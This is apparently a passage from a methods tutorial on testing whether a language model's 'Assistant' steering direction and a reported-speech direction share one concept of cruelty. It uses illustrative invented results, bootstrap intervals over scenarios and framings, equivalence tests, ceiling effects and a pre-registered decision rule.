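For scenario $s$ and framing $f$, let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the percentages of cruel replies without and with steering, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the percentages of cruel story characters. The interaction is the change in replies minus the change in characters:

$$I_{sf} = (r_1 - r_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

Suppose that in the heating scenario, with the one-sentence request, steering raises cruel replies from 8 to 38 percent and cruel landlords in stories from 12 to 16 percent. The interaction is 30 − 4, or 26 points. The full experiment produces 96 such values, one for each scenario in each framing, with these averages:

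| Framing (invented results) | Favours the speaker reading | Favours a shared concept | False dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 22 | −2 | 5 |
| System prompt | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Example exchanges | 19 | −1 | 54 |
| Form | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **23** | **1** | **16** |
| **95 percent interval** | **14 to 32** | **−7 to 9** | **−25 to 57** |

### An interval from scenarios and framings

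The experimenter wants a conclusion that holds for new scenarios and framings, so the interval has to come from resampling scenarios and framings. Resampling tokens would make it too narrow, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) shows that when observations fall into equal groups of $M$ with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the true variance is $1 + (M-1)\rho$ times the naive one. For projections averaged over passages of 100 tokens with a correlation of 0.3, this factor is about 31, so a standard error computed from tokens is about 5.5 times too small.

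Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes a suitable method for a table with rows and columns. The experimenter draws 24 scenarios with replacement, separately draws four framings with replacement, and averages the values where they meet. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average varies. For a complete table, the standard error also has a formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_f}{4} + \frac{V_s}{24} + \frac{V_e}{96}}$$

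$V_f$ is the variance of the framing averages, $V_s$ the variance of the scenario averages, and $V_e$ the variance that remains after accounting for both. In the results that favour the speaker reading, these are 8.5, 49 and 144:

$$SE = \sqrt{2.13 + 2.04 + 1.50} = 2.38$$

This figure needs correcting because there are only four framings. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows that resampling $n$ items shrinks the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.87 for four. Dividing the figure by 0.87 gives 2.75. MacKinnon and colleagues describe an interval that multiplies a bootstrap standard error by a value from the $t$ distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For four framings that value is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for large samples. Multiplying 2.75 by 3.18 gives an interval of 23 ± 8.7, or 14 to 32.

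This still assumes that framing effects are roughly bell-shaped, and four framings are too few to check that. A test with weaker assumptions flips the signs of the framing averages in every combination and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. Four framings have only 16 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, however large the effect. With six framings the minimum is 2/64, or about 0.03, which is a good reason to write six.

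### When the speaker reading wins

In the first set of results, the Assistant probe works on the played role and on Mr Harrow's quoted speech but performs close to chance on the narrator's report of it. The steering results are consistent with this. Steering with the Assistant direction raises cruelty from 10 to 37 percent in replies and from 10 to 35 percent in role-plays, but only from 10 to 14 percent among story characters. The narrator's own cruelty rises by 19 points.

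The reported-speech direction raises cruelty among characters by 21 points and in replies by only 5, so the small change in stories can't be explained by stories being hard to influence. Each direction has the larger effect on one measure, which makes this a full crossover. The success on quoted speech also shows that the direction isn't limited to the model's own turn.

### When a shared concept wins

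In the second set, both probes transfer. The Assistant direction raises cruelty by 24 points in replies and 23 in stories, and the reported-speech direction raises it by 23 in replies and 24 in stories. These results are also evidence against a mixture of separate parts for enacted and narrated cruelty.

The interaction of 1 point isn't significantly different from zero, but that alone isn't evidence of a shared concept, because a tiny experiment would also fail to find a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. If the experimenter has chosen 10 points, the interval of −7 to 9 rules out larger effects. An interval of −20 to 22 would also be centered on 1 but would not rule them out.

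### A dissociation that comes from one framing

In the third set, steering changes replies by 16 points more than it changes stories, but resampling the framings gives an interval of −25 to 57, so the difference is not clear evidence of a dissociation. A paper could easily report one by treating the 96 values as independent, which narrows the interval to 11 to 21.

Leaving out one framing at a time shows why. The average is 20 without the one-sentence request or without the form, and 21 without the system prompt, but it falls to 3 without the example exchanges. The experimenter rereads the examples and finds that those for the Assistant contain two curt replies, while everyone in the example stories is friendly. Steering may only have amplified that curtness.

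Dropping the bad framing doesn't make this result evidence for a shared concept. The remaining three framings give an interval of −8 to 15, which still allows a difference of more than 10 points, and the experimenter chose what to drop after seeing the results. The probes' transfer shows only that the information is available. To fix this, the experimenter needs to rewrite the examples, add framings and collect new outputs.

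### A dissociation that comes from a ceiling

Suppose the experimenter had skipped the pilot and used story requests that tend to produce villains. Steering raises the share of cruel replies from 10 to 40 percent and the share of cruel characters from 80 to 96 percent. The interaction is 30 − 16, or 14 points, and it could appear in every framing. But the share of cruel characters could rise by at most 20 points, so it could not have matched the 30-point rise in replies.

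The two changes are the same size in terms of odds, which increase sixfold for both replies (from 1:9 to 6:9) and characters (from 4:1 to 24:1). *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the general point that an interaction on one scale can vanish on another. Odds aren't necessarily the right scale for cruelty either. It is safer to choose story requests in the pilot that give replies and characters about the same score before steering, here 10 percent. Whichever score then rises more will also rise more on any other scale that preserves order, provided the judge is equally accurate on both.

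### The decision rule

The experimenter should write down the following thresholds before collecting the main data. The 10-point limit is a judgement about what would matter to someone using the direction, and another experiment might need a different limit.

| Measure | Speaker reading | Shared concept | Assistant reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant probe on the played role and quoted speech | At least 0.80 | At least 0.80 | At most 0.60 |
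| Assistant probe on reported speech, and the reverse | At most 0.60 | At least 0.80 | At most 0.60 |
| Change in replies minus change in story characters | Interval entirely above 10 | Interval within −10 to 10, for both directions | Interval entirely above 10 |
| Change in replies minus change in role-plays | Interval within −10 to 10 | Interval within −10 to 10 | Interval entirely above 10 |

A column counts only if the Assistant direction raises cruelty in replies by at least 10 points and the reported-speech direction does the same for story characters. Otherwise, two directions that do nothing would pass the steering tests for a shared concept. The interaction should also be near zero for the random direction and for two batches of unsteered outputs. Kaplan similarly compares two samples from an unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is noise.

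The experimenter should report the result as undecided if any of these holds:

- An interval contains 10 or −10, or a probe scores between 0.60 and 0.80.
- Leaving out one framing moves the average interaction across the 10-point limit.
- Replies and characters differ by more than 10 points before steering, or either exceeds 80 percent after it.
- The judge's $J$ is below 0.6 for replies or stories, or differs between them by more than 0.1.
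- The probes meet the thresholds in one column and the steering results meet those in another.

An undecided result should still come with its interval and the averages for each framing. An interval of −8 to 15, for example, makes a difference of 25 points unlikely, though it doesn't establish a shared concept. The next experimenter can use the interval's width to work out how many framings to write.
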